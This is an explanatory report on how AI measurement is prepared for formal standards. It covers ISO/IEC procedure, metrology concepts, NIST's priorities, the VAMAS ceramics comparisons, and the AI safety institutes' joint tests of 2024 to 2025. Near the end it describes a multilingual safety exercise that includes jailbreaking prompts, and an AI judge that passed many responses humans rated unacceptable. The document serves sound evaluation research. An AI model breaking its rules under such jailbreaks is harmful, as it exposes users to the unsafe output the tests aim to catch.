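# Pre-standardization research for AI measurement: how AI safety institutes and standards bodies prepare material for formal standards

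## How a standard is made, and what has to happen first

Pre-standardization research is technical work that prepares a subject for a standard. Before a committee can specify how to measure something, someone has to define it, try methods in several laboratories, find out why the results disagree, and describe a method clearly enough for others to follow. European Union documents often call this pre-normative research.

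AI is measured with evaluations, which are tests that produce evidence about what a model or system can do or tends to do. Many evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Any laboratory can build its own, so scores from two laboratories may not mean the same thing even when they carry the same label. Testing standards could fix this, but they require groundwork first. Government AI institutes, national measurement agencies and industry consortia now do much of that work.

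For the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standard is a set of rules, guidelines or characteristics, meant for repeated use, that its writers have agreed on by consensus and a "recognized body" has approved. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which can cover any widely used rule. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), opens with the same definition. The recognized body is a standards developing organization (SDO). The SDOs that matter for AI include ISO, IEC, the UN's telecommunication agency ITU, the European bodies ETSI and CEN-CENELEC, and the engineers' association IEEE. A document that an SDO adopts under its own rules is a formal standard. Companies mostly follow formal standards by choice, though a regulator can make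 one a legal requirement.

AI standards are often confused with guidance and proposals. A government agency can publish guidance at any time. It can also submit a text to an SDO as a proposal, but this does not commit the SDO to anything. A text becomes a standard only by completing the SDO's procedure. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a March 2026 slide deck by NIST staff, notes that standards writers have explicitly cited NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023. The framework is still guidance despite those citations.

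### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC share one basic procedure. In the 2026 edition of their Directives, Part 1, ISO/IEC divide it into seven stages.

| Stage | Text | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | Preliminary work item | A committee keeps a subject on its books until it is ripe for a proposal |
| Proposal | New work item proposal (NP) | National bodies on the committee vote on whether to start |
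| Preparatory | Working draft (WD) | Experts in a working group write the text |
| Committee | Committee draft (CD) | National bodies on the committee comment on it |
| Enquiry | Draft International Standard (DIS) | National bodies at large vote and comment |
| Approval | Final draft (FDIS) | National bodies vote yes or no |
| Publication | International Standard | ISO and IEC issue the text |

Countries vote through their national standards bodies. Those that commit to taking part in a committee's work are its participating members, or P-members. According to ISO's explanation of its voting rules, P-members have three months to vote on a new proposal. A majority of them must approve it, and at least five must promise active support and name experts. In a specialised field such as AI testing, a proposal can win a majority and still fail because too few countries have experts to name.

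The working group then writes the text, and can circulate successive working drafts until its experts are satisfied. The parent committee then chooses whether to hold a committee stage, which is optional (ISO, 2020), or go directly to enquiry. To pass either of the two late ballots, a draft needs votes in favour from two thirds of the committee's P-members, and negative votes may not exceed a quarter of all votes cast. If the enquiry vote is unanimous, the committee can send the text straight to publication.

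The older ISO planner that gives those thresholds also sets a maximum of three years for the default track and two for the accelerated one, starting when the members approve the proposal. A project that misses its limit dates faces cancellation unless the committee acts, according to a more recent ISO planner. Running a measurement experiment before approval therefore saves time that the working group would otherwise have to take from its three years.

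A proposer can save more time by submitting a draft with the proposal. Normally, a working group has to prepare a working draft itself. In ISO/IEC's *ISO project development flowchart* (2012), the group studies the submitted draft instead. The votes and everyone's right to object stay the same, but the slow work of writing a first draft has already been done elsewhere.

### Lighter documents and the fast track

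A full International Standard is the most demanding document an ISO or IEC committee produces. The committee can also produce three less demanding kinds of document, which let it publish sooner or make weaker claims.

A *technical specification* (TS) suits a subject that is still developing, or one on which members cannot yet agree to a full standard, so it is often the right choice for a new measurement method. It can contain requirements, and the committee reviews it after a few years and decides whether to promote, revise or drop it. In its plan, NIST counts ISO/IEC TS 17847, then still in preparation, among the groundwork for standards on AI testing.

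A *technical report* (TR) contains only information, such as a survey of practice or a collection of data. It sets no requirements, so there is nothing to comply with. The committee for AI has published one on ethical and societal concerns.

A *publicly available specification* (PAS) is meant to meet an urgent need. It requires less agreement than a standard, and it lapses after some years unless the committee converts it into another kind of document. In the 2012 flowchart, members approve a draft PAS at the preparatory stage, when an ordinary standard still has most of the process ahead of it.

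JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology, has a fast track that accepts another organisation's existing standard, unmodified, directly as a Draft International Standard. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34's *Overview of Fast Track Process from Subcommittee Perspective* (2007), only JTC 1's P-members and its closest partner organisations, known as Category A liaisons, can submit one, and membership of a subcommittee is not enough. A government institute with a good testing protocol would therefore need a national standards body or a liaison organisation to submit it. The protocol would also need to be a standard of some kind already, because the fast track skips the stages in which experts would normally fix weaknesses in the text.

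### Why measurement needs research first

Some standards only require agreement. Many shapes would have worked for an electrical plug, as long as countries agreed on one. A measurement standard also contains the factual claim that laboratories which follow the method will get comparable results, and that those results bear on the question the laboratories set out to answer. This claim can be false even if a committee votes for it unanimously, and only trials can show whether it is true.

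NIST makes the same argument about AI standards in general. Writers who get ahead of the science risk a standard that is "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent", and companies will not adopt a voluntary standard they find useless. Other standards also depend on measurement. A performance-based standard specifies a result and lets the company choose how to achieve it, which is attractive in a fast-moving field, but someone has to be able to check the result. Where no accepted metric exists, standards writers fall back on process requirements, such as assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and keeping records. NIST considers process standards especially important for AI for this reason. The lack of metrics probably also helps explain why the best-known international AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI and sets no score for systems to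 reach.

The people who do this groundwork borrow their vocabulary from metrology, the science of measurement, and from psychological testing. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory wants to know whether a model could help a novice do dangerous work with viruses. It gives the model 100 multiple-choice questions on virology, and the model gets 70 right.

The *construct* is the ability or property the evaluation is meant to measure. Here it is practical help to a novice, and exam knowledge of virology is only a stand-in for that.

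*Validity* is the degree to which evidence and reasoning support the conclusion people draw from the score. A model might answer exam questions well but be unable to help someone whose cell culture keeps dying. The questions might also have been in its training data. In either case, the score of 70 would be a correct count but a poor basis for conclusions about novices.

*Uncertainty* describes the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the thing measured, given what is known. If the 100 questions are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, the standard error of the score is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 100, or about 0.046, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 61% to 79%. A second model that scores 75% on another such sample is not distinguishable from the first. This interval reflects only the uncertainty from sampling questions. The wording of the prompt, the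 model's own randomness and the scoring method add more, as does capability elicitation, the adjusting of prompts, tools and settings until a test shows what a model can really do. Ten thousand questions would shrink the interval to about one point either way, but they would not improve validity, because the test would still measure only how well the model does on virology exams.

*Repeatability* is agreement between results when the same laboratory measures the same thing again, with the same procedure and equipment, within a short time. *Reproducibility* is agreement when the laboratory, the people and the equipment change. Metrologists can quantify both, and they usually measure reproducibility with an interlaboratory comparison, in which several laboratories measure the same thing to see how closely their results agree and why they differ.

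Machine-learning authors often use "reproducible" in a much weaker sense, meaning that anyone with the code, data and settings can rerun the experiment and get the same number. This is useful because it catches errors and some kinds of dishonesty. Suppose the virology laboratory posts its code and everyone who runs it gets 70. A second laboratory works from the written description, phrases the instructions a little differently, lets the model write longer answers, and gets 58. Many machine-learning researchers would still call the first result reproducible, but a metrologist would say that the method reproduces badly. A standard is a written description that strangers will follow with their own tools, so a standards committee has to care about reproducibility in the metrologist's sense.

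### Who does the work

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI and study how to test it. Several, including the British one, now the AI Security Institute, have dropped "safety" from their names but still do much the same work. The institutes have access to models, and their staff know how to probe them. Most are young and not used to working in standards committees.

National measurement agencies, such as NIST in the United States and the National Physical Laboratory in Britain, are much older than AI safety institutes. They maintain units and reference materials, and have long experience of finding out why two laboratories get different results from the same sample.

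National standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and Britain's BSI, represent their countries in ISO and hold the votes. An institute that wants its method in an international standard has to persuade one of these bodies to propose it, or get its own staff nominated as experts to the working group.

Consortia are groups of companies, universities and non-profit organisations that agree on methods among themselves. They can move faster than an SDO because they set their own rules for who takes part and what counts as agreement. Outsiders may not accept the result as a standard because of those rules.

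Much of this work takes place in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint committee for AI standards, which has led international work on the subject since 2017. ANSI runs its secretariat and the United States provides the chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). At that time SC 42 had published 33 documents, including the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 22989 on concepts and terminology, and had more than 30 in preparation.

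### The American arrangement

In the United States, private organizations write the standards, while in many other countries the government drives standardization. Hundreds of standards development organizations (SDOs) are based in the United States, though most do not work on AI. Federal officials sit on their committees alongside representatives of companies, universities and consumers, and NIST stresses in its plan that the government is one participant among many. In articles about AI, the phrase "NIST standard" nearly always refers to guidance rather than a formal standard.

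According to the NIST slides of March 2026, NIST instead conducts pre-standardization research, contributes expertise to the committees that develop standards, and helps people adopt the resulting standards with tools for putting them into practice. It also helps other Americans do all of these things and coordinates the federal agencies that take part in AI standards work, according to the same slides.

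NIST first gathers the views of interested parties in the United States, then forms its own position and argues for it in the SDO's committees. The same slides list its contributions to more than a dozen SC 42 projects, including performance metrics for classification and a series on testing AI systems. In early 2025 NIST also began writing zero drafts, which are full preliminary texts meant for submission to an SDO. This work brings its research role about as close to writing standards as the American system allows.

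One strength of this arrangement is that companies are more likely to use a standard they helped write, and foreign competitors have less reason to see it as American regulation in disguise. It is weaker for measurement, because careful interlaboratory work costs money and gives no single company an advantage, so a system led by private interests will tend to supply too little of it. If public research agencies don't make up the shortfall, nobody will.

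### Changing names: the Network and the US institute

Governments began to organise AI measurement across borders on 20 and 21 November 2024, when the US departments of Commerce and State hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. According to ANSI, the United States became its chair, and the other founding members were Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. The members chose to focus on the risks of synthetic content, the testing of foundation models (large models that serve many purposes) and risk assessment for advanced systems.

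A year later, the members narrowed the programme. They met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the ten members are the same as at the start and that the new name reflects a longer-term interest in rigorous, comparable methods of evaluation. The change brought the Network closer to the subject matter of standards, but it is still not an SDO because it has no procedure for adopting them. Its publications have the status of guidance from a group of governments.

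The American member began as the AI Safety Institute, which the United States announced in November 2023 and placed inside NIST. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference work.

The third name followed from an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". The order covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but not existing rules, contracts and grants, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. It changes no technical category, since SI takes over the existing definition of AI in US law. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new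 definition to Congress. By the day after the order, NIST had retitled its general page on AI *Super intelligence*. Some federal agencies were still writing "AI" in early December, according to Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

The institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to its official NIST page, where some older items still appear under CAISI. The tasks listed there are mostly evaluation and security work: voluntary agreements with developers, tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessments of foreign systems. Its supporting role in standards is to help NIST staff assist industry in developing voluntary standards, and to work with them for US "dominance" of international ones. The group that leads NIST's AI standards work is in another part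 of the agency, the Information Technology Laboratory.

The new vocabulary is a nuisance for standards and could become a bigger problem. SC 42, its terminology standard and the standards that build on them all use "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, warned that federal terms could diverge from those in international standards, state laws and company compliance programmes. As long as the two terms share one definition, a note saying so is enough. If Congress adopts a different definition for SI, American guidance and international standards could end up covering different systems.

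### What NIST considers ready

Some AI subjects are more suitable for a standards committee than others, and NIST sorts them accordingly in *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (AI 100-5). NIST first published the plan in July 2024, and the current edition (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) has only minor editorial updates. NIST staff were still presenting the same order of priorities in March 2026.

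They weighed four questions for each topic: whether experts widely see a well-defined need, whether international involvement would improve the standard, whether delivering it early would make it more useful, and whether enough foundational science exists or could soon exist. They used judgement rather than a scoring formula, and NIST acknowledged that the field would benefit from a more rigorous way to assess readiness.

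| Readiness | Topics |
|---|---|
| Urgently needed and ready | Terminology; measurement methods and metrics; origins of digital content; risk management; security and privacy; transparency between the parties who build and use AI; training data practices; incident response |
| Needed, but more scientific work or maturity required first | Resource consumption of AI models; conformity assessment; datasets for testing and evaluation |
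| Needed, but significant foundational work required | Interpretability and explainability; the arrangement of work between humans and AI; performance and resource use of AI hardware |

Measurement is thus in the top group, listed under testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), NIST's collective name for ways of checking AI systems. A topic qualifies for this group even if the science gives a strong basis for a standard on only one of its parts. For measurement, the parts that qualify are fairly general. NIST names methods that apply to many kinds of test, such as how to demonstrate construct validity, and practices for testing bias and fairness, on which researchers had already done a lot of work.

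AI safety institutes spend much of their time on the topics that NIST holds back for further study. These include protocols for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and for evaluating effects on people in realistic settings. NIST also doubted that anyone could yet standardize measurements of how well safeguards work, or say which forms of testing suit particular safety risks.

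Test datasets rank lower because, in NIST's view, people have to agree on what to test and how before they can agree on the data to test it with. AI developers have mostly worked in the opposite order, publishing benchmarks and competing on them before asking what the scores measure. Much of the pre-standardization research in AI tries to answer that question for benchmarks that are already in wide use.

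Standards committees have not always waited for the research. In 2024, NIST set aside red-teaming, among other subjects, as possibly too immature for a standard. By March 2026, NIST's list of its contributions to SC 42's projects included a series on testing AI, with two parts on red-teaming.

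## The model from materials science: VAMAS

The Versailles Project on Advanced Materials and Standards (VAMAS) is an international arrangement for pre-standardization research, in which national laboratories, universities and companies try out measurement methods before a committee turns them into standards. It grew out of the G7 summit at Versailles in June 1982, where the leaders proposed 18 technical projects to promote new technologies and trade in them. VAMAS is the only one still running. Within four years it had become a $2-million-a-year venture, according to *Versailles Materials Project Moves Toward Independence*.

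The case for VAMAS was practical. Early and Rook (1996) pointed out in *Versailles project on advanced materials and standards (VAMAS)* that traditional tests do not suit advanced materials. If a seller in Japan and a buyer in Germany each use their own test on a new ceramic, they have no common way to settle whether a delivery meets the contract.

### Members and working areas

The founding members were Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Communities. Seven more, including Brazil, India and South Korea, joined in 2007 and 2008, and China joined in 2013. Each member sends up to three representatives to a steering committee, according to the British Measurement and Testing Association's page *Versailles Project on Advanced Materials and Standards (VAMAS)*. The committee approves projects and appoints the leaders of the technical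 working areas, which are groups that each focus on one class of material or measurement, such as ceramics or graphene. *Research Activities*, by Japan's National Institute for Materials Science, counts 45 working areas since VAMAS began, and more than 500 participants in over 80 projects.

Participants do not have to work for a government, and some come from outside the founding countries. For example, the five American laboratories that reported on a ceramics project in 1992 were from NIST, NASA, a university and two companies.

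### A comparison of ceramics tests

That project tested the fracture toughness of ceramics, which is how well they resist the growth of a crack. Engineers want to know this because ceramics are brittle. In 1988 the Japan Fine Ceramics Center organised a round robin, a comparison in which every laboratory tests samples from the same source, and twenty-three laboratories agreed to take part. *Fracture Toughness of Advanced Ceramics at Room Temperature* (Quinn, Salem and colleagues, 1992) compares the American results with those of thirteen laboratories that had reported earlier.

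The center sent each participant twenty small bars of a silicon nitride used in car turbochargers and twenty of a zirconia-alumina composite. It also sent instructions for three methods. In *indentation fracture*, the operator presses a diamond pyramid into the polished surface and measures the cracks that spread from the dent. In *indentation strength*, the operator makes a similar dent and bends the bar until it breaks, so nobody has to measure a crack. In the *precracked beam* method, the operator squeezes the bar in a jig until a crack forms, breaks the bar, and measures the original crack on the broken face.

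| Method | Silicon nitride (MPa√m) | Zirconia-alumina composite (MPa√m) |
|---|---|---|
| Indentation strength | Average 5.7, laboratories consistent | Average 6.7, laboratories consistent |
| Precracked beam | Most results near 5.6 | Most within a range of 0.75, one laboratory far higher |
| Indentation fracture | About 5.0 to 6.6 | About 5.3 to 9.2 |

Two quite different methods gave nearly the same toughness value for silicon nitride, which is some evidence that both measure a real property of the material. But they are not fully independent of earlier work, because the constant in the indentation strength equation came from tests on materials whose toughness people thought they already knew.

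Indentation fracture gave inconsistent results, mostly because people could not agree where a crack ended. The calculated toughness depends on the crack length to the power of −1.5, so reading a crack 10% short raises the result by 17%, and reading a crack 10% long lowers the result by 13%. Errors of that size could make the highest result 1.34 times the lowest. The actual ratio was 1.32 for silicon nitride but 1.7 for the composite, so something else must have contributed to the composite's spread. Based on NIST's measurements, one possible cause is that the cracks made at the lighter of the two prescribed loads were too short for the equations to hold.

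The instructions also caused problems. They gave two versions of each indentation fracture equation, and some American participants used the wrong definition of hardness, an error of 3.9% that Quinn and colleagues later corrected. The instructions also specified a jig for the precracked beam. Several American laboratories tried to order it from Japan, ran into administrative difficulties and built their own. Some laboratories with home-made jigs then struggled to produce proper cracks, while those with the Japanese design had little trouble.

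One American laboratory's high results for the composite seemed to come from a mistake. Its staff had not stained the original crack, so they measured a ridge that almost certainly marked where the crack had reached just before the bar snapped. In this composite a crack can grow steadily for a while, and the material probably resists it more as it grows, so the result depends on which crack length is used. The instructions did not cover this problem. Quinn and colleagues concluded that it was unclear what the measured toughness meant for this material.

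Most of the other faults have simple remedies, such as a single equation, a specified jig and a better microscope. Quinn and colleagues also favoured bending the bars at four points instead of three, because the three-point fixture required operators to position the crack within a fraction of a millimetre. Quinn reports in *The Fracture Toughness Round Robins in VAMAS* that VAMAS went on to run five international round robins on ceramic toughness in thirteen years, with as many as forty laboratories. VAMAS's general guidelines for such comparisons (VAMAS, 2017) condense ISO's guidance on validating methods, testing laboratories' proficiency and producing reference materials.

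### Repeatability and reproducibility in numbers

ISO 5725, the usual standard for analysing these comparisons, splits the disagreement into two parts. It treats each result as the overall average, plus a bias that belongs to the laboratory, plus a random error that differs every time. If the bias and the random error are independent, their variances add up:

s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

Here s_r is the repeatability standard deviation, s_L is the standard deviation of the laboratories' biases, and s_R is the reproducibility standard deviation.

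The indentation fracture results for silicon nitride give a rough example. Scatter within a laboratory was typically 0.15 to 0.3, so let s_r be 0.2. The laboratories' results covered a range of 1.6, from 5.0 to 6.6. With fifteen or so laboratories, a range usually spans about three and a half standard deviations, which puts s_L at about 0.45. Then:

s_R² ≈ 0.45² + 0.2² ≈ 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24

This makes s_R about 0.49, and differences between laboratories account for more than four fifths of the variance. In 95% of cases, two results should differ by no more than about 2.8 standard deviations. That limit is 0.55 for results from the same laboratory and almost 1.4 for results from two different laboratories, on a material whose toughness is below 6. So a buyer whose result is one unit below the supplier's would have no good grounds for complaint.

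A standards writer needs the two parts separately because they call for different remedies. A large s_r points to a noisy test or uneven samples, and repetition helps because averaging n results divides s_r² by n. Repetition does not reduce s_L², so if each laboratory in the example averaged ten measurements, the variance would fall only from 0.24 to about 0.21. A large s_L means that each laboratory is consistent but differs from the others, usually because the written method leaves something open or the instruments lack a common reference. The writers then need to tighten the text, specify the equipment or supply a reference material. A small s_R does not prove validity, because all the laboratories might share the same bias.

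The formula also assumes that everyone uses the same method. *How reproducible are methods to measure the dynamic viscoelastic properties* (2018), a comparison of tests on porous elastic materials, applied it to laboratories that used different techniques because there was no more suitable standard. AI laboratories that each test a model with their own prompts and software would not meet the assumption either.

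### From comparison to standard

VAMAS cannot adopt a standard itself. It signed agreements with ISO in 1993 and IEC in 1995, under which the two bodies would publish Technology Trends Assessments (TTAs) drawn from its work. A TTA is an intermediate publication that circulates a method or classification under ISO's name well before a full standard is ready.

BMTA lists five TTAs, dated 1994 to 2007. The first set out a classification system for technical ceramics, which ISO's committee on fine ceramics, TC 206, adopted as ISO 15165. The others covered tensile tests on metal composites, the use of neutrons to measure residual stress, heat conduction in thin films, and creep and fatigue in cracked components. VAMAS work has led to more than 85 national, regional and international standards, so most results must have reached the standards committees by routes other than TTAs.

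ISO lists VAMAS as a Category A liaison to a subcommittee of TC 202, its committee on microbeam analysis. This status lets VAMAS contribute to the committee's work but not vote. Shared staff probably matter at least as much as formal liaison. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) leads the writing of many ISO and IEC standards and also leads VAMAS comparisons, so the people drafting a standard can know first-hand where a method went wrong.

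Surface chemical analysis, which identifies the substances in the outermost layers of a material, was one of the first VAMAS working areas. It had 26 projects by 1989, according to *VAMAS surface chemical analysis technical working party* (Seah, 1990). Cedric Powell was the first leader of the VAMAS group. ISO formed a committee for the subject, TC 201, in 1991, and its seven subcommittees first met in 1993, according to *Activities of ISO technical committee 201 on surface chemical analysis* (Powell and Shimizu, 1994). *Importance of VAMAS and ISO in Developing Reference Standards and Documentary Standards* (Powell and Shimizu, 1998) describes a division of work in which VAMAS developed reference standards, against which laboratories check their measurements, and TC 201 developed written standards.

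VAMAS still supplies material to TC 201. In September 2024 it invited laboratories to try out a common file format for surface-analysis data. Participants use worked examples to judge whether the format is readable and useful (VAMAS, 2024). The organisers plan to publish the results in a technical report and a journal paper, then draft a format for future proposals to TC 201.

In ceramics, a method called surface crack in flexure has gone from VAMAS research to an ISO standard. The operator makes a small surface crack in a bar and bends the bar until it breaks. The working area has been active since 1987, according to Quinn in *VARMAS After Twelve*, and VAMAS ran a comparison on this method after the 1989 one. NIST produced a reference material, a set of five silicon nitride bars, alongside a 1999 test standard from the American body ASTM. Three methods, including surface crack in flexure,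 give identical results on those bars. ISO (2003) then published the method as ISO 18756, sixteen years after the working area started, and confirmed the standard in 2019.

### How far the model fits AI

VAMAS depends on samples that stay the same. A bar of silicon nitride is as tough in Maryland as in Nagoya, and when a test destroys it, another bar from the same batch can replace it. Different groups can also share a sample. National measurement institutes studied the same gold nanoparticles as a parallel VAMAS comparison, according to *Nanoscale reference and test materials for the validation of characterization methods*. Some AI models are better samples than any ceramic because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so every laboratory can hold an exact copy. But the strongest models mostly run on their developers' own computers, and a developer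 can alter a model between two laboratories' tests or withdraw it. Sixteen years might be tolerable for a general method, but a test designed around particular models would be obsolete long before then.

Unlike materials tests, AI tests can also become less useful once published, because their questions can leak into the training data of later models. Pressing a diamond into one ceramic bar has no effect on the next batch. Keeping the questions secret protects them but makes it harder to find out why two laboratories disagree. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for releasing results on individual test items. Such data could help explain these disagreements, as the separate crack measurements did for ceramics, but later models can learn the questions if they are released with the results.

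The hardest problem is agreeing what to measure. Materials scientists had some of this trouble with the composite, but several methods agreed on silicon nitride, and a theory of cracks helped explain why the composite behaved differently. Nobody has a comparable reference case for an AI model's tendency to deceive its users, or for how much a model would help a novice do dangerous biology. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, draws on research into the construct validity of benchmarks.

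Access to AI models is also unequal. The Japanese center sent every laboratory the same twenty bars of each material, but problems still arose because some participants could not get a particular jig. An AI developer decides who may test an unreleased model and how closely they may examine it. A government institute that has an agreement with the developer can therefore run experiments that a university without one cannot repeat.

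None of VAMAS's 45 working areas covers AI evaluation, and the 2024 call for the file format mentions AI only as a tool for analysing the data. The closest AI counterpart to a VAMAS round robin is the series of joint tests that the AI safety institutes began in 2024.

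## Joint tests by the AI safety institutes, 2024 to 2025

Between November 2024 and July 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes published three joint testing exercises. In each, several members tested AI models together, mainly to find out how such tests should work and secondarily to learn about the models. Only the first exercise led to published results from different laboratories on the same test. In the other two, the institutes mostly divided the work.

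| Published | Subject | Models | Institutes that ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, San Francisco | Mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Llama 3.1 405B | US, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025, Paris | Safety in ten languages | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Singapore, Japan, Australia |
| July 2025, Vancouver | Agents: fraud, data leaks, hacking | Two in each half, unnamed | Singapore, UK, Australia, EU, France, South Korea |

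The February exercise also had a smaller cybersecurity part, which the UK institute led and ran.

### The pilot

The US, UK and Singapore institutes ran the first exercise in October and November 2024, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta publishes, on three public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 contains questions about short passages. Some of them have no answer in the passage, so the benchmark also measures how often a model invents one. MMMLU tests general knowledge in fourteen languages. The institutes knew that good models already scored near the top on the first two, but they wanted to study the procedure, which did not require a hard test.

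The institutes' experts met weekly and recorded their choices, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's output. They used two software toolkits, the UK institute's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, partly to see how well the two worked together.

On GSM8K, the three institutes used methods that looked almost identical. Each put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same eight examples. The US scored 96.4%, the UK 94.8% and Singapore 89.9%. The institutes exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to output parsing and token limits. In parsing, a program extracts the final answer from the model's text. A token limit caps the length of that text, and a token is roughly a word or part of a word. If the program extracts the wrong text, or the limit cuts off the reasoning before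 the answer, a model that solved the problem gets no credit. After the corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

Only the lowest score changed. The error was evidently real, but the institutes looked for it because the scores disagreed. They would probably have missed a mistake that brought two laboratories' scores closer together. The participants discussed registering their methods before future tests and agreeing on how to report negative results, which would help with this problem.

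The institutes deliberately used different prompts on SQuAD2.0. They scored answers with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's words that belong in the correct answer, and recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the model produced. If the correct answer has two words and the model gives those two plus two others, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

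| Institute | Prompting on SQuAD2.0 | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| US | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| Singapore | Four examples, no step-by-step reasoning, basic instructions | 77.5 |
| UK | No examples, no step-by-step reasoning, basic instructions | 73.3 ± 0.4 |

The US institute had spent extra time tuning its prompt to this benchmark. Someone who wants to know the most a model can do should tune the prompt, but someone comparing ten models for a buyer may prefer one plain prompt for all of them. The American and British prompts differed in both their reasoning and their instructions, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

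### How far apart the laboratories were

The standard deviation between laboratories measures their disagreement. The first three GSM8K scores have a mean of 93.7, and they lie 2.7 and 1.1 points above it and 3.8 below it. The squared deviations add up to 22.9. Dividing by two, one less than the number of laboratories, gives a variance of 11.5 and a standard deviation of 3.4 points. With Singapore's corrected score, the variance is 0.76 and the standard deviation 0.9 points, so the two repairs removed more than nine tenths of the variance. For SQuAD2.0, the standard deviation is 4.7 points, at least eleven times the uncertainties that the US and UK reported.

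Those uncertainties seem to describe something else. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and the standard error of a 96.4% score on that many questions is

√(0.964 × 0.036 / 1319) ≈ 0.005

or 0.5 points, exactly what the US institute reported. The formula also gives the UK's 0.6. For the 11,873 questions of SQuAD2.0 it gives roughly 0.3 and 0.4, although F1 scores are not simply right or wrong. The ± figures therefore appear to reflect only the sampling of questions. But the laboratories shared their questions. If the sample happened to be easy, it was easy for all three, so this uncertainty cannot explain why they disagreed.

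The results don't measure repeatability either, because each institute published only one, so nobody can use ISO 5725 to separate scatter within a laboratory from bias between laboratories. This hardly matters for SQuAD2.0, where the bias would still round to 4.7 points even if repeated runs scattered by half a point. On the corrected GSM8K scores, however, the same scatter would account for a third of the remaining variance.

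Three laboratories are also too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. Treating them as a random sample from a normal distribution gives a 95% interval of about 2.5 to 30 points for the SQuAD2.0 figure. The same figure from fifteen laboratories, roughly as many as reported results in the ceramics comparison, would have an interval of 3.4 to 7.4 points.

The 4.7 points are not strictly a measure of reproducibility either, because the laboratories did not all follow the same method. They show what could happen under a badly written standard. An instruction to "test the model on SQuAD2.0 and report F1" would permit all three prompts, and therefore scores more than nine points apart for the same model. The institutes' remedies were to document such choices and to report the distribution of scores across several prompting strategies.

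### Ten languages and an AI judge

Only the US institute ran MMMLU, so the pilot has no results from other laboratories to compare on that test. The model did better in English than in any other language, and far better than in Yoruba or Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, and members of the Network thought native speakers could help make the test fairer.

The second exercise brought in those speakers. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the summary that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) released in Paris. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual part in full. That part began with 699 English prompts from existing datasets, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its own rules. The institutes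 translated them into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 translated prompts. Some languages covered only part of the set. Cantonese had 148 prompts and Farsi had 248, and neither set included jailbreaking, so their overall results are not comparable with those for Japanese.

Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, wrote the guide for the human annotators and led the analysis. Japan translated one of the datasets for all the participants. Canada annotated Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, and France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Australia and Singapore each annotated one of the other translated languages.

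The models were Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, which appear in the results as A and B with no indication of which is which. Vij and colleagues report that both have 20 to 30 billion parameters. That fits Gemma, but the Mistral Large with public weights has 123 billion, so anyone repeating the test would first have to ask the institutes which model they used.

Human annotators judged an average of 85.1% of Model A's responses acceptable and 73.7% of Model B's. Acceptability rates tended to be slightly lower in other languages than in English, by up to 10 or 15 points. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models responded acceptably only about half the time.

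The institutes also tested whether a third AI model could do the annotators' job. Many laboratories already use AI models this way because human annotation is slow and expensive. The model's labels differed from the human ones in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in each of the other four languages.

A low disagreement rate can hide a serious weakness, as the Japanese institute's detailed counts show. Its annotators reviewed 800 responses to the prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property, 400 from each model, and found 111 unacceptable. The AI judge had accepted 59 of those, more than half, but it rejected none of the responses the annotators accepted, so it disagreed with them on only 7% of the 800. The Japanese team thought the judge showed promise for screening, which seems generous, since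 a screening tool needs to catch harmful responses.

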